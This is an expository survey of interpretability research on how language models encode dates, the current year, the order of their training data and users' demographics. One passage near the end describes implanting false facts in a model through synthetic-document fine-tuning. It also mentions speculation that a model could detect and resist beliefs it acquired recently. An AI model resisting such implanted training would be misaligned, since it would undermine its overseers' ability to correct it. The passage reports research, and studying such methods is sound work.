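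A date is linearly readable if some weighted sum of the activation's coordinates comes close to it. The activations themselves need not lie on a line. In the extreme case, twelve months are spaced evenly around a circle, so December is next to January and no direction in the plane puts the months in order. A linear probe for the month number, from 1 to 12, still reaches an R² of 0.63, so we can't tell from an R² in that range whether the activations form a line or a loop.

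The distinction also matters for steering, because moving an activation far in the probe's direction takes it off the curve, to a place where no real date lies. Modell therefore uses a different vector for each target year.

### Years across languages and date formats

Other experiments put the year in the prompt and examine how the model arranges the years it reads. In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) wrote dates from 1990 to 2024 in three formats and five languages and fitted linear probes for the year, month and day. High probe scores here are not evidence of stored knowledge, because the date is in the prompt. Bhatia and colleagues wanted to know whether models with a cleaner linear arrangement of dates are also better at answering questions about dates and times.

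Across models, the correlation between the probe's R² and accuracy is 0.77 in English and 0.75 in Chinese, but 0.44 in German, 0.34 in Arabic and only 0.10 in Hausa. The year usually mattered more than the month or day.

In Hausa and Arabic, the main problem is instead that tokenizers break dates into awkward pieces. One tokenizer splits the Hausa month "Oktoba" into three fragments and "2034" into single digits. The more a tokenizer breaks up a date format in this way, the lower the accuracy on date arithmetic, with correlations of −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic. All of these findings are correlational, as Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge, and two languages are weak evidence about languages with little training text in general. More or better training data might produce both a tidier year axis and better answers.

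The spacing of the years is uneven too. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked twelve models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Most models' ratings fit best with a distance that depends on how far each year is from 2025. For two years $i$ and $j$ on the same side of 2025, it is

$$d(i,j) = \left|\,\log|2025-i| - \log|2025-j|\,\right|$$

By this measure, 2005 and 2015 are 0.69 apart, while 1925 and 1935 are only 0.11 apart. Probes on the Qwen models show that early layers mostly reflect the years' numerical values, and that the distance relative to 2025 becomes readable in the middle and later layers.

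Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025. When they instead estimated it from the ratings, they got 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for the largest Qwen model and 2010 for the largest Llama model. These estimates are rough, and similarity ratings are an indirect measure of which year a model treats as the present. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses verb tense, a more direct test.

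## The date of a text and the year a model takes as the present

A magazine article from 2009 about the fall of the Berlin Wall is about 1989, but it was written with the vocabulary and knowledge of 2009. *Time Masking for Temporal Language Models* (2021) calls the year a text is about its focus time and the year it was written its creation time. A language model that processes the article also treats some year as the present, and that year affects whether the model continues "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will".

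A longer text contains most of the clues to when it was written, whereas a song title gives little indication of the song's release date. *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues* (2012) assigned documents to periods using only changes in word frequency over time, years before the first transformer. A probe that predicts a text's date should therefore be compared with a high baseline.

### Ranking texts from early to late

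Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, put texts in date order without access to any model's layers. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and which companies such as OpenAI and Voyage AI offer online. Their method starts from $K$ pairs of seed texts, each with an early and a late member. It subtracts the early vectors from the late ones, adds up the differences, and scores any other text $c$ by the cosine of its angle to the result:

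$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (\text{late}_k - \text{early}_k), \qquad \text{score}(c) = \frac{c\cdot d}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

The vector $d$ is the mean late vector minus the mean early vector, rescaled, so this is the cruder kind of probe, which needs no fitting. The scores put the texts in order but don't assign years to them. Feuerstein and colleagues compare this order with the true one using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A τ of 0.8 means that 90 percent of pairs are in the right order.

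Their first corpus is the State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With three seed pairs, the results were as follows.

| Speeches by | τ, Voyage AI's voyage-lite-01 | τ, OpenAI's ada-002 |
|---|---|---|
| All presidents | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Republicans | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Democrats | 0.71 | 0.80 |

These high scores are weak evidence that the axis distinguishes anything finer than which president gave a speech, because the corpus is small and has only a few speakers. Clinton and Obama gave about eight speeches each. An axis that separated Clinton's speeches from Obama's but ordered each president's speeches at random would have a τ of about 0.53. If the ranking also included the six seed speeches, and they came out at the two ends, τ would be 0.78. The ranking may have included them, since Feuerstein and colleagues mention leaving the seeds out only for their other corpus.

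The other corpus is much larger. It covers the World section of a major newspaper from May 2020 to October 2025, with one vector per day, the average over the titles and subtitles of that day's articles. Here the researchers chose seed days in three ways:

- the first and last days of the period
- random days, sorted by date so that the earlier half served as early seeds
- random days, assigned to early and late without regard to their dates

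The last of these is the control, since an axis built from it should not order the remaining days. Seeds from the two ends of the period gave high correlations for every model tested. Sorted random days gave even higher correlations when there were many of them, and far higher ones than the control. So the ordering doesn't depend on the unusual news at either end of the period, and an arbitrary direction doesn't produce it.

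The control doesn't show what the axis consists of, but a test outside the seed period suggests that it mostly follows changes in what the news is about. The axis could order days between its seeds but failed on days before or after them, and seeds closer to the tested days worked better. A general direction for "written later" should work in other periods too, but there is no reason to expect an axis that runs from pandemic news to news of the war in Ukraine to order the news of 2025. Feuerstein and colleagues draw much the same conclusion.

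### Names, events and topics

If changing topics explain the order, the date should be harder to decode when the topic is held fixed. Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, sorted about three million conclusions from biomedical abstracts into 407 thematic clusters. Within each cluster, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to distinguish conclusions published in the earliest quarter of the years from those published in the latest quarter. Mean accuracy was 84.7 percent, so broad topic can't be the whole explanation. But a cluster on diabetic complications still contains new drugs, new methods and new names for both, and the researchers masked none of these. They also left out the middle half of the years, which makes the task easier.

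Feuerstein and colleagues masked years, events and people's names in some further tests. They report that the order still emerges, but they call these results preliminary and give no figures.

*HUE* (2022) tested masking in a different kind of experiment, fine-tuning models to date historical Korean documents written in Hanja, the Korean form of Chinese characters. When the researchers masked all named entities, one model's score rose by 5.8 points to 83.6 (F1, a measure that combines how many answers are right with how many cases the model finds). They suspect that place names used throughout the era had been a distraction. The remaining words and style contain enough information to date these documents. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights to suit the task, so the result can't show what the models represented beforehand.

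None of these studies compares a probe on masked text with a word-count floor for the same masked text.

### Steering a model towards another century

Steering can test whether information about a text's period affects what a model writes. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with four generative models and periods centuries long. The English periods were Old (450–1150), Middle (1150–1500), Early Modern (1500–1700) and Modern. The researchers had each model do the same tasks in the persona of each period, and subtracted its mean activation in the modern persona from its mean activation in each older persona. In some versions they mixed in the corresponding difference for real historical texts. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model answered modern questions.

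When the base version of Qwen2.5-14B was steered towards Early Modern English and asked how one should live a good life, its answer began "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". The model also predicted held-out Old English texts much better with the Old English vector than with vectors for later periods. Its activations therefore contain directions for a period's language, and these directions affect the output. This is less surprising for Old English, which is practically a foreign language to a modern reader, than it would be for the difference between 1995 and 2005.

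An and colleagues also tested whether the vectors carry more than style. They collected sentences with the same meaning in the language of different periods, found the main directions in which their activations differ, and removed these directions from the steering vector. Then they measured what share of the people and things named in the output belong to a later time than the target period. With their best method, this share fell slightly for the Qwen model, from 0.19 to 0.17. But it rose for the Old period, and in Google's Gemma-2 it generally rose whichever method they used. So the people and things a model mentions seem to depend partly on the style it is writing in.

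The measure has a flaw. The share of names that are too late and the share that fit the period should add up to 1, but in the main test on the Qwen model they average 0.26 and 0.61, which add up to 0.87. Presumably some outputs name nothing that can be dated, and these count as free of anachronisms.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested finer distinctions through prompts alone. Each of its 866 questions requires an answer that fits a particular context between 1831 and 1930, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. To judge the style, the researchers trained a separate classifier that estimates when a passage was published. No model was fully convincing. But reasoning models could typically tell that their own poor answers were weak when the researchers presented them as multiple-choice options. A model may therefore have information about a period without using it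 in its own writing.

### The year implied by verb tense

A text's grammar can depend on the present even when the text doesn't mention it. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues gave models the prompt "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of past forms ("was", "were") with those of present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). Across the years 1950 to 2050, these five words receive over 90 percent of the probability on average. The associative current year is the first year for which the past forms are less likely than the others.

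For 13 base models, the year the model takes as the present differs from the end of its training data by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which finds the month whose version of a set of documents the model predicts best, is off by 2.71 years on the same models. Including the month in the prompt reduces the error to 0.75 years, and more than half of the remaining error comes from one model, OLMo2-7B, for which the switch falls five years too late.

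The yearly estimates are exact for four models, a year late for one and one or two years early for the other eight. The early estimates make sense if the models follow the tenses in their training text, because writers have had decades to describe 1990 in the past tense but only months to describe the last year before the cutoff that way.

The researchers could check this explanation on OLMo2 because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. OLMo2 was pre-trained in two stages on different collections of text. In a sample from each stage, the researchers counted which verbs follow the exact phrase "In [year] there". They also did a looser count of which years and verb forms occur in the same sentence.

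| | Implied year, stage 1 | Implied year, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

Simple counts give nearly the same years as the models. The tense-implied year is a good estimate of when the training data end, but a model can produce it without a general concept of "now".

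Tests that avoid year numbers gave similar results. The researchers gave OLMo2 models prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' cutoff, yet the past tense was still more likely, as it was for every other event. The researchers also asked for the latest holder of each of 18 titles and offices, such as host of the Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4 percent of the time and an outdated answer 81 percent of the time. The date probes show that large models represent the dates of people and works fairly well, but these small models don't seem to compare an event's date with the present when they choose a verb.

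### Searching for the direction behind the tense

Van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find out how OLMo2-7B gets from a year to a tense. This method finds a direction by its effect on the output instead of taking one from a probe. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*.

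Researchers first write down a simple algorithm that the model might implement. Here the algorithm has two steps: read the year, then choose the tense. Then they take pairs of prompts, such as "In 1960 there" as the recipient and "In 2035 there" as the donor, and swap the part of the activation that lies along a direction $u$ of length 1:

$$\tilde h = h_{\text{recipient}} + \left(u\cdot h_{\text{donor}} - u\cdot h_{\text{recipient}}\right)u$$

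If $u$ carries the year, then after the swap the model should continue the 1960 prompt as it would continue the 2035 prompt, with "will" or "is". $u$ starts out arbitrary, and gradient descent adjusts it until the swaps have the predicted effect as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs for which the swap gives the predicted result. When a variable needs more than one dimension, the method learns a rotation of the activation and swaps several of the rotated coordinates.

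Because the search is trained to succeed, it can go wrong in the same way as a flexible probe. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if arbitrary non-linear maps replace the rotation, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In their experiments, such maps reached 100 percent accuracy on a grammatical task using language models with random weights. A search limited to one direction has far less freedom, but it still needs an untrained model as a control.

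Van Adrichem and colleagues trained the search on 20,480 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000, and repeated it for every token and layer. On the last token of the year, a single direction controls the tense from layer 4 to layer 22. They then ran several controls at the same token:

| Control | Accuracy, layer 4 (%) | Accuracy, layer 12 (%) | Accuracy, layer 22 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 14 | 14 | 14 |
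| Search on an untrained model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor without a year ("In summary there") | 0 | 2 | 39 |
| Donor with a number in a sum ("100 + 200 + 1876 is") | 100 | 87 | 35 |
| Prompt in capital letters | 74 | 61 | 39 |

The random direction scores 14 percent because the same tense is correct for both years in 14 percent of the pairs, so a swap with no effect counts as correct there. The untrained model has no tense pattern. Capital letters lower the score, so the direction is somewhat sensitive to the form of the prompt.

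In the row for sums, 1876 works as a donor in early layers even though it is just a number to be added, so the direction there mostly holds the number itself. In later layers it works much less well, which suggests that the direction has become specific to years. Geiger and colleagues met a similar ambiguity in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their search found a representation that stored the identities of two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". It had perfect accuracy and looked like a representation of the relation between the words until they inspected it more closely.

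The swaps change the year that the model reads in the prompt but not the year at which the tense switches, and the experiment didn't find a place where the model stores 2023 as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare the process to factual recall, in which a model retrieves "Paris" from "Eiffel Tower". Here it retrieves a tense from a year. To test the comparison, they set the outputs of attention or the MLPs to zero, five layers at a time. The effect was largest at the year in early layers and at the end of the prompt in later layers, which agrees with the swaps and with earlier work on how models recall facts. On this account, the current year is the point in a long list of learned associations where "was" changes to "is" and "will", rather than an activation.

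### The year a model states

The researchers also asked for the current year directly, using ten prompts such as "Today, the year is", and called the average answer the declarative current year. After pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years between prompts. After supervised fine-tuning, it answered 2023 to every prompt, and the probability it gave to its answer rose from about 6 to 60 percent. The most common year in the fine-tuning data is also 2023.

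To separate the effect of learning to answer questions from that of the years in the data, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model settled on 2021, so practice at answering questions is enough to make the answers consistent. In eight other runs, they shifted every year in the data by a fixed amount, which ranged across runs from 35 years back to 200 years ahead. The year the model stated was within one year of the target in every run, but the year implied by its use of tense matched the target in only one.

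Setting parts of OLMo2-7B to zero revealed no common mechanism for the year the model states as the present. The parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question, and the most influential position was often the first token of the prompt, even when that token had nothing to do with time.

### Changing the current year

Many developers tell their models the date in the system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OLMo2-1B with the system prompt "The current year is 2023" and then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model correctly stated the year in the prompt in 94.6 percent of the 351 cases. The tense-implied year matched the prompt in 1.7 percent of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

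They also tried editing the weights. One edit changes the single fact of what the current year is, and another changes the associations between many years and their tenses. The results for two target years show how differently the two measures respond:

| Method | Target 1988: stated | Target 1988: implied by tense | Target 2058: stated | Target 2058: implied by tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2058 | 2030 |
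| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2058 | 2050 |
| Editing the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2058 | 2022 |
| Editing year–tense associations | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2060 |

If a model used one variable for the current year to produce both answers, changing that variable would change both. Here, either answer can change while the other stays near 2023. This is much stronger evidence against a shared variable than a failed prompt alone, since the prompt might just have been too weak. Before any intervention, the two years agree because both come from text that ends at about the same time.

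The separation is less complete in some larger models. With a system prompt and no extra training, Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and adjusted its tenses to exactly the right year in 53.3 percent of cases. The 9-billion-parameter model of the same family also stated every year correctly, but its tenses matched the right year in only 1.1 percent of cases. Size alone doesn't explain this difference, because the tenses of Google's smaller Gemma3-4B matched in 39.9 percent of cases, even though it stated the right year in only 23.1 percent. These scores count only exact matches, so a model that missed every target by one year would score zero. The study tested no model with more than 27 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may well connect the two years better.

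The similarity ratings that Li and colleagues collected give another rough estimate of the year a model takes as the present, such as 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B and 2011 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers also looked at neurons that respond more strongly to "Year: 1985" than to "Number: 1985". In several models, the average activity of these neurons is lowest at one year and rises for years before and after it. This low point might be an internal marker of the present, but Li and colleagues did not test whether changing the neurons' activity changes the models' answers.

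A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore a poor check of whether a model is reasoning as if it were an earlier year. The model's knowledge may not change either. When *The Memorization Problem* (2025) instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010, the model still used data it had memorised about later years.

A probe for "the current year" has a similar problem. Its labels could come from the year the model states or the year its tenses imply, and a direction that predicts one may not affect the other. Both years depend on the data used late in the model's training. *Fresh in memory* (2025) tests whether activations also reveal when a model learned about a particular thing.

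## When a fact was learned during training

A model is trained on text in some order, but the text doesn't record that order. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger looked for a trace of it in the model's activations. This is hard to study in an ordinary model, because few developers publish the order of their data and the same fact may appear in thousands of documents. The researchers therefore took a model that was already trained, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, and taught it new facts in an order they chose.

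### Six groups of aliases

The facts are answers to simple questions about 16,000 famous people, such as when each person lived and what they did. The researchers replaced each name with an alias, a random string like "sjdhf", and used it in every question about that person. Llama learned a lot about Cleopatra in pretraining, but anything it associates with "sjdhf" must come from the fine-tuning. In a second version of the data, the aliases are phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse" and the wording of the examples varies much more.

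The researchers divided the people into six groups of roughly 2,600 and fine-tuned the model on each group in turn, with five passes through each. They then asked the model questions like "What does sjdhf mean?", a form that never occurred in the fine-tuning, and recorded the activations at every layer and token. To tell two groups apart, they trained a logistic regression probe on 80 percent of the aliases and tested it on the other 20 percent, which the model had seen during fine-tuning but the probe had not.

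The aliases are random strings, so they give no clue to when the model learned them, unlike headlines, whose wording can hint at their year. If the groups are properly matched, no prediction based on wording can beat chance, so the floor is 50 percent. The ceiling is 100 percent, because anyone with the training log could look up each alias. No attribute in the earlier sections has such a clear floor. The researchers checked it in three ways. Probes scored 50 percent on the model before fine-tuning, so the aliases themselves don't differ between groups. They also scored 50 percent on a model that learned all six groups mixed together from the start, which rules out a difference in the people or the answers. Shuffling the labels gave 50 percent too, as it should if the probing procedure is sound.

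### Six averages on a line

For each group, the researchers averaged the activations of its aliases at one layer and token, which gives six points $c_1, \dots, c_6$. They then defined an axis from the first group to the last:

$$u = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{r,\,q}\left(c_6^{(r,q)} - c_1^{(r,q)}\right)$$

Here $r$ ranges over two fine-tuning runs and $q$ over four test questions. The six averages fall in training order along this axis. Groups 1 and 6 are expected to be far apart in the runs that define the axis, but the definition of the axis does not require groups 2 to 5 to fall in the right order between them. The averages also fall in training order in two further runs, which had different aliases and were not used to define the axis. For each run, the chance of this happening with a random order is 1 in 720.

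Each run's averages lie on a nearly straight line when plotted with a second axis, with larger gaps between the more recent groups. The line is straight only in this projection, and the averages follow a slight curve in the plane where they vary most. The order of the groups depends little on which two groups define the axis. An axis through groups 5 and 6 still puts the earlier groups in order, while one through groups 1 and 2 puts a few neighbouring groups out of order.

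The lines from the four runs are also roughly parallel, although the runs share no aliases. The researchers suspect that the direction existed in Llama before fine-tuning. One possible reason is that documents on the same topic might arrive close together during pretraining, so a model could predict better by keeping track of what it had seen recently. The researchers consider this explanation less plausible because developers usually shuffle their data, which removes the advantage.

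### Telling early from late

Averages can line up neatly even if the individual aliases overlap a lot, as they do here. The plane where the averages vary most contains only about 1 percent of the total variance of the activations. Probes can still separate the first group from the last quite well:

| Condition | Accuracy, group 1 against group 6 (%) |
|---|---|
| Random strings as aliases | over 90 |
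| Natural phrases as aliases | about 80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, training only a small add-on to the weights | about 85 |
| Random strings, after 30 more passes over mixed data | about 63 |
| Natural phrases, after 30 more passes over mixed data | about 60 |

An accuracy of 90 percent is 80 percent of the way from floor to ceiling. The signal appears at the end of the alias and at the last token of the question, mostly in the upper half of the layers. Repeating examples isn't necessary, since a single pass over 20 different examples per person gave the same accuracy as repeated passes over four. Small Qwen2.5 models also show the effect.

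Accuracy is higher the further apart two groups were in training. Among neighbouring groups, the recent ones are easier to tell apart, so groups 5 and 6 are easier to separate than groups 1 and 2. This is evidence against the explanation that group 1 is special because the model was still learning the question format. If that were the cause, group 1 would stand out from group 2, while groups 5 and 6 would look alike.

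For the last two rows of the table, the researchers added a seventh stage with all six groups shuffled together. This stage did not reward the model for keeping the groups apart, but after 30 passes their averages were still in the original order, though closer together. The 63 percent is the best result from several layers and tokens, so it is slightly inflated. But with about 1,000 test aliases, chance alone would rarely get a probe past 55 percent. The researchers suggest that the distinction persists because it does not increase the training loss, so gradient descent does not remove it.

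The researchers also tested whether the model can report the stage. They took a model fine-tuned in two stages and trained it further to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8 percent of the aliases left out of this extra training, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. So the model can be trained to use this information in its answers. The researchers don't claim that models use it in normal operation, and they did not test this by steering the model along the axis or removing the axis.

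### What the axis measures

The order of the groups could reflect when an alias first appeared in training or when it last appeared. To find out which, the researchers trained the model on one of the old groups again as a seventh stage. That group's average moved to the most recent end, which suggests that the order reflects the last appearance. Sometimes the groups that had originally followed it moved too, and their order reversed.

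Recency doesn't explain everything. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 pushed its average further towards the recent end, so the amount of training also matters. After the mixed stage, the model had trained on all the groups equally recently, but their order remained. An average over all encounters would explain this better, but not perfectly. The signal should then keep fading, because the original five passes make up half of all encounters after five mixed passes and a seventh after thirty. But the probes' accuracy stayed mostly flat after the first few passes.

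### Size, confidence and familiarity

The probes might also detect some simple side effect of recent training. The researchers tested several candidates on a model fine-tuned in two stages.

The probes might be detecting the size of the activations. At the last token, activations for second-stage aliases are about 4.5 percent longer on average. But at another token the average lengths are identical, and probes still reach about 70 percent accuracy there. The researchers also computed six statistics of each activation, including its length and its largest value, and sorted the aliases into bins by all six at once. They discarded aliases until every remaining bin had equal numbers from each stage, which left a probe little to gain from these statistics. At most of the last ten tokens, a probe trained on this balanced set did about as well as one trained on a random subset of the same size.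 This rules out the six statistics as the main explanation, but not some other, unbalanced property of the activations.

The model might also predict the next word more confidently after a name it learned recently. Balancing seven statistics of the output probabilities again made a difference at only two tokens, though a larger one. The researchers then had the model write 20 continuations from each position. Balancing how uncertain and how varied these were lowered accuracy by several points at most positions, so confidence seems to explain part of the signal but far from all of it.

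*Fresh in memory* also lists loss among the explanations it rules out. The closest controls it describes are the probabilities of earlier tokens in the prompt and the uncertainty of the continuations, both measured on the test questions. They don't measure how well the model still answers the questions from its fine-tuning, such as when "sjdhf" was born. The model may well answer those from the later stage better, because new training tends to overwrite what came before. How strongly the model remembers an alias therefore remains a possible explanation.

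Familiarity is the hardest alternative explanation to exclude. Other researchers had already found directions that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger drew an axis from never-seen aliases to seen ones, and it also put the six groups in training order. Training order might therefore be a finer version of familiarity, with recent aliases as the most familiar. The effect of extra passes fits this explanation well. But in the later stages of training, group 1 lands in the same place as never-seen groups on the training-order axis, while a different projection separates them clearly, which suggests that a single scale isn't enough. The researchers leave open whether familiarity and training order both reflect some notion of confidence that their statistics don't capture.

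### Traces of order in ordinary pretraining

These experiments fine-tune fairly small models on artificial data, and whether a similar direction records the order of pretraining is an open question. The best evidence that pretraining leaves any trace of its order comes from model outputs. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, took passages from the published training data of the Pythia and OLMo models. They then correlated the probability that the finished model gives each passage with the passage's position in training:

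$$\rho\left(\log p(x_i),\; t_i\right)$$

Since the developers had shuffled the data, the content of the passages can't produce a correlation with training order, just as the spelling of the aliases can't. The correlations are real but tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1. Even at 0.1, the probabilities would correctly order only about 53 in 100 pairs of passages, and Kuditipudi and colleagues needed up to a million passages to detect the weaker correlations. But in one OLMo model, the order of the first pass through the data was still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens.

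Models also don't learn each fact at a single point in pretraining. *LMEnt* (2025) counted a fact as learned if the model could answer at least one question about it, and compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. The models kept learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining, including some facts that had appeared more than a thousand times between two checkpoints.

The order of pretraining data affects what a model knows at the end. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained 6-billion-parameter models on web snapshots in chronological or shuffled order. Each chronological checkpoint was most accurate on facts from the year just before its data ended. The shuffled model was most accurate for 2015 and 2020 and fell towards chance for 2024. The comparison is imperfect because the shuffled data run from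 2020 to 2024 and the chronological data from 2018 to 2025.

The yearly checkpoints from this project would be a natural place to look for a training-order direction, but a probe trained on them would lack the clean baseline of the alias experiment. Late in chronological training, a model learns mostly about late years, so the probe could rely on who was in the news at the time rather than on training order.

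### Old and new facts in conflict

Suppose a model has learned two names for the head of a company, first the old one, then the new one. If it could distinguish the name it learned later, it could in principle output that one. This would help only if training order matched calendar order, as it does when developers train on chronological data or update a finished model. In shuffled data, an article from 2012 may well come after one from 2023.

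*Fresh in memory* also reports an experiment in which every person appeared in both of two training stages, but with different questions in each. A probe for the stage in which a particular question had appeared was only about 60 percent accurate, and the signal disappeared entirely after mixed training. The strong signal therefore reflects when a name appeared in training. Two conflicting facts about one company are more like two questions about one person, where the signal is weak.

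*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied real conflicts of this kind, using 8,746 changes of office such as new chief executives and heads of state. In 4 to 10 percent of the changes where a model could produce the newer name, depending on the model, it preferred the older one but switched when the question included a date. Swapping in a single activation from the dated question changed the answer in 72 to 85 percent of these conflicts. Adding the average change in activation that a date causes worked in 29 to 62 percent, compared with 18 to 31 percent for a random vector of the same length. Some success is expected, because the researchers selected cases where a date helps. The direction they found relates to the period a question asks about, and their tests don't show whether the model also tracks which name it learned later.

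A model can't know what changed after its training cutoff, but its activations partly predict which facts will change. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues trained probes to recognise facts that have changed since the cutoff. The probes scored a changed fact above an unchanged one in 80 to 93 percent of pairs, even when all the questions were about years after the cutoff, which made the year less useful as a clue. Much of this may come from general knowledge of how often different kinds of facts change, such as that a football club replaces its coach more often than a company changes owners. When only 20 percent of the answers could be checked, using the probe to choose them found 63 percent of the outdated facts, compared with 49 percent for a baseline that uses how quickly such facts tend to change.

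Older facts can also leave traces after a model stops giving them as answers. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers trained a model on one fact after another. The model typically still assigned statements of an earlier fact a higher probability than at the start, even when it failed every question about that fact. The form of the later facts mattered most for keeping earlier ones usable. Training the model on varied examples of the later facts instead of a repeated statement raised retention by 37.6 percentage points, so order alone doesn't determine what a model can still recall.

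Training order also matters to researchers who implant beliefs in a model by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents. An author summary of *Fresh in memory* speculates that a model could detect and resist beliefs it acquired recently, but offers no evidence that any model does. Training order is a more immediate problem for probes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 20 false facts in Llama 3.1 8B and trained probes to distinguish false statements from true ones. They also implanted 20 true facts, because such a probe might otherwise detect only what the model learned last. When they left the true implants out of the probe's data, the probe identified false claims about events before the model's cutoff more easily, as expected if it could use recency or the style of the synthetic documents as a shortcut.

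## The age, gender, education and class of a chatbot's user

Someone who asks a chatbot for travel tips rarely gives their age or income, but their writing style and the places they mention may hint at both. Such hints can help a model predict the rest of the conversation, because people of different ages and incomes would continue it differently. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) used linear probes to look for a "user model", an internal record of who the user is. They tested for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama-2-Chat-13B, a version of Llama 2 that Meta trained for conversation.

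The probes' high scores are much harder to interpret here than in the training-order experiments, which used random aliases, because the wording of these conversations reveals nearly everything about the user's age, gender, education and class.

### Role-played users and two kinds of probe

Chen and colleagues needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given attribute. The released data contain between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute.

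The researchers trained two probes for each attribute. For the "reading" probe, they added the beginning of a statement about the user, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at its end. For the "control" probe, they took the activation at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. The reading probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate and the control probes 91 to 96 percent.

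The researchers then steered the model as it wrote, using a probe's weights for the desired class at several layers. For each attribute, they prepared 30 questions whose answers might depend on it and had the model answer each one under two contrasting settings, such as high and low socioeconomic status. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for the large majority of questions. Although slightly less accurate, the control probes steered the model better than the reading probes. This is presumably because the reading probes' directions fit a position where the model is completing a statement about the user, and an ordinary reply contains no such position.

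The dashboard in the paper's title displays the estimated attributes next to the chat and updates them during the conversation. Users can also change an attribute, and the system then steers the model to match. In a study with real users, the estimates were right 78 percent of the time after six turns. Participants liked seeing the model's internal state, which helped them notice biased answers. The researchers also tested probes on Reddit posts by real people and got scores of 0.85 and 0.70. Real people seem to reveal less about themselves than role-played ones.

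### What the wording gives away

Viégas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, raised the main objection to the probes in a talk, where she asked whether the model has a "world model or a word model". She gave the example of a user who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe for socioeconomic status classifies this user as wealthy, but it may be detecting only that the message mentions an expensive car.

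As a baseline for these probes, Garg measured how well a classifier performs using only the words, pairs of words and short letter sequences in a conversation.

| Accuracy | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common class | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Reading probe | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Control probe | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Wording floor | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
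| Floor, user's turns only | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Floor, Llama-2-Chat conversations only | 0.93 | 0.77 | – | 0.97 |
| Floor, trained on GPT-3.5, tested on Llama-2-Chat | 0.88 | 0.76 | – | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's 95 percent interval, and every control probe scores below the floor. The classifier that sets the floor scores about as high when it is given only the user's turns, so it can predict the user's attributes without the chatbot's replies.

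The last row tests whether the classifier had learned how GPT-3.5 plays a user, and Garg concludes that it partly had. Comparison with the row above supports this for age, where accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.88, and for socioeconomic status, where it falls from 0.97 to 0.90. Accuracy hardly changes for gender, so the wording of Llama-2-Chat's conversations seems to reveal gender less clearly in the first place. The released data have no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.

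Llama-2-Chat may still have a user model. A probe would score about 0.98 on these conversations if the model worked out every user's age, but it could score the same if the model only kept track of which words had occurred, because the role-players wrote their messages to reflect the attribute. Conversations with a low floor would better distinguish these possibilities. The transfer from GPT-3.5 to Llama-2-Chat comes closer to this, with a floor of only 0.76 for gender, but Chen and colleagues trained their probes on both sources together, so there is no matching probe score.

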